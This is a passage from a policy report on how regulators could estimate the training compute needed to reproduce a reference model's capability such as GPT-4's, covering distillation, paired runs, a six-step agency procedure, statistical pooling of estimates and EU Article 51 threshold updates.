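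Checking developers' compute reports is harder than writing the reporting rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures from developers. None has an independent technical way to verify these figures or detect whether a developer used distillation to stay under a threshold. Cloud companies' billing records could show how long a developer used the companies' chips, but not that some of the training text came from a model trained elsewhere.

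### Measuring the independent cost directly

No share of the teacher's compute, added to a distilled model's own, gives the compute needed to reach the same capability independently, so a regulator that needs this number has to measure it another way. The cleanest option is to train a model on text from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, as in the ladders of small models described earlier. But a model trained on old text may still not be independent, because older models can also help after the main training run. Besides using QwQ-32B's examples, Alibaba had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct sort the questions for Qwen3's reasoning training and remove those that were too easy to answer or too hard to check. The same model scored some of the answers during the final round of reinforcement learning.

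An independent run would have to replace all of this help with people, simple programs or clearly weaker models. That would make data preparation slower and more expensive, but may not add much training compute. Part of the work, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, needs no teacher. Alibaba used only 3,995 such problems to improve its largest model's reasoning, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 training steps. But the model had already learned from QwQ-32B's examples, which an independent developer would have to replace.

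Finding out how much a teacher saves takes less compute with paired runs. A researcher trains two models of the same design on the same number of tokens, one with the teacher's help and one without. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* used this set-up, comparing each student with a baseline trained on ordinary text alone. A single pair shows how many points the teacher adds to a test score. To express that gain as compute, the researcher also has to train larger unassisted models until one matches the assisted model's score.

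Suppose the assisted model uses 10²² FLOP and scores 60%. Unassisted models score 52% with 10²² FLOP, 56% with twice as much and 60% with four times as much. At this scale, the teacher's help reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4. The four runs together take 8 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost $110,000 to $170,000 at the rental prices used earlier. If the same factor applied to the smallest model known to match GPT-4, which used 10²³ FLOP, training an equally capable model without a teacher would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

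The factor may well be different at that scale, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with smaller budgets to see whether it changes. Epoch AI would like to see experiments that measure the gains from better data and post-training at larger scales, which is mostly missing from existing work on the origins of algorithmic progress. Both models in a pair also need the same practice with the test format, because the teacher's text may already include such practice.

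Openly documented models offer a third source of evidence. Some developers publish their complete training data and code, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. Anyone can check which text came from other models, remove it and train the model again, which amounts to a paired run. If a documented model was built without using a comparable or stronger one and still matches the reference model, its training compute is an upper bound on the compute needed to reach that capability independently. Few such models exist, and even public data can depend on a strong model, as FineWeb-Edu does.

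### Should distilled models count at all?

Researchers who estimate catch-up progress disagree about whether to include distilled models. Scher includes them, arguing that developers will by default use existing models to train new ones, whether to write data, supply probabilities or do some of the engineering. He sees no principled reason to exclude that help. He acknowledges that not everyone has access to these models, and mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

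Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main analysis because they want to know how a model's capability depends on the compute of its own final training run. Distilling a company's largest model into smaller ones can distort this relation, because the smaller models become more capable than their own compute would suggest. This flattens the line relating capability to compute. In their formula, a flatter line means a smaller *k* and a faster estimated rate of progress.

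Including distilled models allowed Ho and colleagues to add a fourth family, Qwen 2.5. Its *k* is 0.15, compared with an average of 0.168 for the three Llama families. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because Llama 3.1 has an even lower *k* of 0.12, and as far as Ho and colleagues know, Meta didn't distil its smaller versions.

Another reason to exclude distilled models applies when estimating how capable the best models can become. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't let developers reach higher capabilities with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting that reduction as "effective compute" at the frontier would therefore exaggerate what the best-funded developers can do next.

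Each choice is right for its own question, and a regulator has to decide which developer it is worried about.

| Situation | What to count |
|---|---|
| A developer can download a strong model or buy its output | The student's training and the generation of its data |
| A company trains a large model in order to produce several small ones | The same, plus a share of the large model's training |
| A developer has no access to comparable or stronger models | The result of an independent run, or an estimate from paired runs |

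For GPT-4's capability, the first row applies to nearly everyone, because models that match or exceed it can be downloaded and their developers can't take the copies back. A regulator that based its threshold on the compute needed to reach that capability independently would miss most of the developers who could now match GPT-4.

The teacher's compute should be counted differently when only one closed model has reached the capability. That model's owner can refuse to sell access or limit how much output each customer receives, so other developers have to reach the capability largely on their own. If much of the measured fall in compute comes from using teacher models, a limit on the largest training runs would also slow everyone who would have learned from the resulting models. That delay lasts only until someone releases an open model with the same capability.

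## How could a regulator turn these methods into one published figure?

No law seems to require a regulator to estimate the compute needed to reproduce an old model. Several laws provide for updating a compute threshold but don't specify a method.

### What the law requires

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP "when necessary", in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission adopts the amendment itself, by delegated act, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend to six. The text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original number. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act that month, left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU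 Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

An update under Article 51 might not follow GPT-4's capability, because its stated purpose is to make the threshold "reflect the state of the art". The European Commission explains in a Q&A that it may change the number so that it continues to single out the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read the Act the same way. They report that the compute of leading training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a threshold that followed those runs would rise from 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell 3-fold a year, a threshold that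 followed the capability would instead drop to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Because the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 144, the Commission has to decide what the threshold should follow before it measures anything.

An estimate of the compute needed to reproduce a reference model's capability could help the Commission even if the threshold never changes. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. An estimate would show the panel how little training compute a model can use and still be worth examining.

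California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As enacted, it requires the state's Department of Technology to review that definition every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. The department could use an estimate of reproduction compute but doesn't have to. Three months before the law passed, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates, and that distillation and synthetic data complicate the accounting. They wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold.

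New York's RAISE Act doesn't appear to require such an estimate either. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and no comparable federal duty seems to have replaced that requirement.

### A procedure in six steps

The closest published proposal is in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). An expert panel would adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model. The panel would use a large safety margin and a broad set of tests, which the paper does not specify. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), likewise propose regular reviews by regulators and expert groups.

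The table works through the steps for GPT-4. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and the JRC is the Commission's science service. CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) test AI models for the American and British governments.

| Step | Data needed | Who holds the data | Who could do the work |
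|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the test and GPT-4's scores | GPT-4's answer to every question, with prompts and settings | OpenAI, and anyone who can still run the March 2023 version | UK AISI or CAISI, with OpenAI's help |
| 2. Collect reports on compute and data origins | Model size, tokens and chip-hours, and every model that wrote, chose or graded training data | Developers, and cloud companies for chip-hours | AI Office |
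| 3. Find the matching models with the least compute | Scores of small models on the frozen test, and the reports from step 2 | Developers of closed models; anyone can test open ones | AI Office, UK AISI or CAISI |
| 4. Train a ladder of small models | A good training recipe and text of known origin | Developers that publish their data and code | JRC, or a university under contract |
| 5. Commission one confirming run | The ladder's forecast | Whoever trained the ladder | A contractor, with a separate agency scoring the result |
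| 6. Publish two figures with intervals | All the results | The agencies above | AI Office |

For the first step, the regulator needs the exact test questions and GPT-4's answer to each one, not just a published average such as 86.4% on MMLU. It should also run the test several times to see how much the score varies. Using more questions makes the comparison more precise. If two models each get about 60% of 200 questions right, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5 points. If scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a 5-point error corresponds to a factor of about 3 in compute. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, or a factor of 1.4.

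The second step is the hardest to enforce. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But the models that set compute records are small, and the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, the smallest known match for GPT-4, is close to that threshold. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence also don't have to supply technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The AI Office would therefore depend on published papers and voluntary answers for many of the most relevant models. CAISI and UK AISI rely mainly on voluntary agreements for all models.

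The regulator also needs a way to check the reports. The JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes the study by Erben and colleagues, suggests checking whether different ways of measuring compute agree, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors get access to a company's training processes and records of compute use. They define four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. A developer that hid its use of a teacher model might therefore pass an audit today, so the figure for independent developers should depend mostly on the regulator's own training runs, where it controls the data.

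In the third step, the agency keeps separate lists for models developed with and without help from a comparable or stronger model. A model of unknown origin goes on the assisted list. The agency itself should also recalculate the compute of every record-setting model.

The ladder needs training text and methods that don't depend on strong models. The regulator then budgets for the confirming run from the ladder's forecast, perhaps adding 50% to allow for luck. A run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1.4 million to $2.1 million, which a government can afford, and public computers are large enough for it. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's speed, so the run would take the whole machine a little over a day. The team that trains the model shouldn't see the test questions, so a different agency should do the scoring. To estimate how much compute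 a teacher model saves, the regulator would also need a few smaller paired runs.

A regulator may be shorter of staff than of chips. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Assigning five of them to reproduction costs would take up about a seventh of the unit in a year when it also has to start enforcing the Act. The European Commission (2025) describes the JRC's studies as groundwork for assessing the compute, capabilities and risks of general-purpose models, so the JRC may be better placed to do the training runs. The AI Office could then include the finished figure in its existing reviews. In November 2026 it presented one on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

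Each figure also needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. A published compute figure could likewise lapse after a year, or as soon as someone confirms that the reference capability can be matched with less compute.

### Combining the results

The confirming run and the released models each give an upper bound, and the ladder gives a forecast. All of them can easily be off by a factor of 2 or more, so it makes sense to combine them on a logarithmic scale. For example, averaging the logarithms of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP gives 10²³ FLOP, while the ordinary average is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which barely depends on the smaller number.

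Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator wants the independent reproduction cost of a reference model called R:

- The confirming run matched R with 10²⁴ FLOP. The logarithm of the minimum is therefore at most 24.0.
- The ladder forecasts 4 × 10²³ FLOP, a logarithm of 23.6. Its standard error is 0.4, a factor of 2.5 either way.
- A released model, trained without a teacher, matched R with 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The regulator judges that a developer trying to save compute would have needed about 2.5 times less, which gives a logarithm of 23.2, with a standard error of 0.5.

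If the errors in the last two estimates are independent, the standard method is to weight each by one over the square of its standard error. The weights are 6.25 and 4, so the combined estimate is

(6.25 × 23.6 + 4 × 23.2) / 10.25 ≈ 23.44

or 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its standard error is 1 / √10.25 ≈ 0.31, and the 80% interval runs from 1.1 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Both estimates use R's score on the same frozen test, so an error in that score shifts both in the same direction. Suppose this shared error has a standard error of 0.3, already included in the 0.4 and the 0.5. Averaging reduces only the errors that the estimates don't share, so the combined standard error rises to 0.37, hardly better than the ladder's 0.40 alone. The 80% interval now runs from 9 × 10²² to 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

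The same mistake is easy to make with real data. For example, the two estimates of GPT-4's compute depend on the same leak, and the analyses by Scher and by Ho and colleagues overlap. Before combining estimates, a regulator should list the sources behind each one, then either treat estimates that share a source as one or model their shared error as above.

Last, the regulator applies the bound from the confirming run by cutting off the part of the distribution above 10²⁴ FLOP (about 7%) and rescaling the rest. The central estimate falls slightly, to 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 9 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. If the run had succeeded with 3 × 10²³ FLOP instead, it would have cut off nearly half the distribution and lowered the central estimate to 1.6 × 10²³. A confirming run is therefore most informative when it has a real chance of failing, though a failure wouldn't justify cutting off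 the values below the compute the failed run used.

For teacher-assisted compute, suppose paired runs show a 4-fold saving, with an error of a factor of 2. Dividing by 4 gives about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. The interval widens to roughly 1.7 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP because it also includes the error in the saving. The compute used in any successful independent run is also an upper bound on the teacher-assisted compute needed.

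The regulator should publish both intervals, because the central estimate may not be the right place for a threshold. If the threshold is set at the low end of the relevant interval, there is only about a 10% chance that a matching model could be trained with less compute. But it would also cover many weaker models whose developers used compute less efficiently. That is acceptable if crossing the threshold only leads to a notification and a test, but much less acceptable if it leads to expensive duties.

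### When the reference model disappears

OpenAI can stop offering the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at any time, and the regulator would then have only the answers it had already collected. It should therefore collect far more than it needs at first, say answers to 10,000 questions, and keep most of the questions and answers sealed. At 2,000 questions a year, the supply would last five years, and no developer could train on the questions before they were used. Alternatively, the regulator could ask OpenAI to keep a private copy running for it, which a large company could do at little expense.

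The regulator can also choose stand-ins, which are open models that score about the same as GPT-4 on the frozen test. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the regulator can give it new questions indefinitely. It would need several stand-ins, because any one may have a different mix of abilities from GPT-4. Phi-4, for example, is close to GPT-4 on MMLU but probably knows far fewer obscure facts. The regulator would also have to compare each new stand-in with GPT-4's original answers, because errors would accumulate if it compared each one only with the last. Four comparisons in a row, each with an independent error of 1.5 points, would give a total error of about 3 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, that is a factor of 2 in compute.

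Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Leaked questions and training on similar tasks are bigger problems than the newest models all scoring near 100%, since the regulator only needs to know which small models reach GPT-4's level. Keeping questions secret helps prevent leaks, and varying their format helps with training on similar tasks.

A stronger reference model might score 99% on every available test. A weaker model might then match its scores, so the regulator would need harder tests before it could use the stronger model as a reference. When the regulator switches references, it should publish figures for both models for at least a year, so that readers don't mistake the change of reference for a change in training methods.

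### Should the threshold follow the figure down?

Heim and Koessler argue that the rate of efficiency gains is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. A model with GPT-4's capability may become less dangerous over time, for instance if AI helps cyber defenders more than attackers, or if fewer people want to misuse it. In that case, the threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is or rise. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but a lower threshold would bring many more start-ups and universities under the rules.

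They also point out that Article 51's reference to hardware efficiency may rest on a misunderstanding. Faster or cheaper chips don't change how many operations a capability takes, only how many people can afford to run them. The article omits two reasons for an update that they consider crucial: a better understanding of which models are risky, and changes in how well society copes with them.

Barnett disagrees with Heim and Koessler largely because their thresholds serve different purposes. Barnett has a ban in mind and argues that states must lower the threshold as the compute needed falls, because a single miss could be disastrous. A catastrophically dangerous model may need tens of thousands of chips to train but only a few to run, and once it exists, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Heim and Koessler use the threshold as a filter, and if it misses a model, the regulator can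 still act when the model turns out to be risky.

Barnett also argues that lowering the threshold eventually stops working, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose a rule let anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring. Running at 40% of top speed, those chips can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. They could reproduce a capability that first took 10²⁷ FLOP once the compute needed had fallen 5,000-fold. That would take almost eight years if the requirement fell 3-fold a year, and less than four if it fell 10-fold a year.

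His remedy is to restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would be awkward for a regulator that pays for such research. A confirming run that matches GPT-4 with record-low compute also produces a recipe for doing so. This hardly matters for GPT-4, because anyone can already download an equally capable model. If the reference model has no open equivalent yet, the regulator should keep the recipe secret and publish only the figure, or use a rougher estimate.

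The figure also only partly serves Barnett's aim, which is to stop certain models before anyone trains the first one. A regulator can measure the compute needed to reproduce a capability only once some model has it, so the figure can show how quickly others could follow but not how much compute the first dangerous model will take. Barnett wants governments to act early because he expects no clear warning before that point.

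### Measuring every year or fixing a schedule

A legislator could avoid all this work by writing a schedule into the law, such as halving the threshold every six months. A schedule would cost almost nothing to run, and developers would know years ahead which rules will apply to them. Bertuzzi sees a tension between keeping up with the technology and keeping the law predictable, and a schedule makes a changing threshold as predictable as possible.

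Errors in a schedule compound. A threshold that halves every six months falls 4-fold each year. If the compute needed to match the reference model actually falls 10-fold a year, after three years the threshold is 16 times too high. If it falls only 2-fold a year, the threshold is 8 times too low. The schedule would also keep lowering the threshold indefinitely. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold reaches 10²² in five years, little more than the compute of a good academic project today. The law would therefore need a floor, or a date on which the schedule expires.

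Yearly measurement prevents these errors from building up, but it also involves a delay. If a delegated act takes six months to come into force and stays in force for a year, the estimate behind it is 18 months old by the end. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, it will have fallen 32-fold by then, and the threshold could be further off than the fixed schedule would be after three years. If it falls 3-fold a year, the error is about 5-fold. Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. An agency could test new small models that often, but the Commission could hardly change the threshold as frequently.

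Combining the two would work better than either alone. The threshold would fall on a schedule between measurements, and each new measurement would reset it. If the schedule cut the threshold 4-fold each year, then 18 months after a measurement it would be off by a factor of about 4 if the compute needed had actually fallen 10-fold a year, and by a factor of about 3 if it had fallen 2-fold. Heim and Koessler mention thresholds that move automatically, though their example is tied to the largest training run, and they would still let regulators override the rule. Lawyers would need to determine whether Article 51 lets the Commission replace a number with a formula.

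The resets don't have to be expensive. The first full round might cost $5 million to $11 million, mostly for staff and experiments, if it resembles the project at 10²⁴ FLOP priced earlier. After that, the regulator could run the frozen test on new small models throughout the year and train a new ladder every year for tens of thousands of dollars. It would need another confirming run only when the estimates from the ladder and the released models differed by more than, say, a factor of 3, or when both were well below the scheduled threshold.
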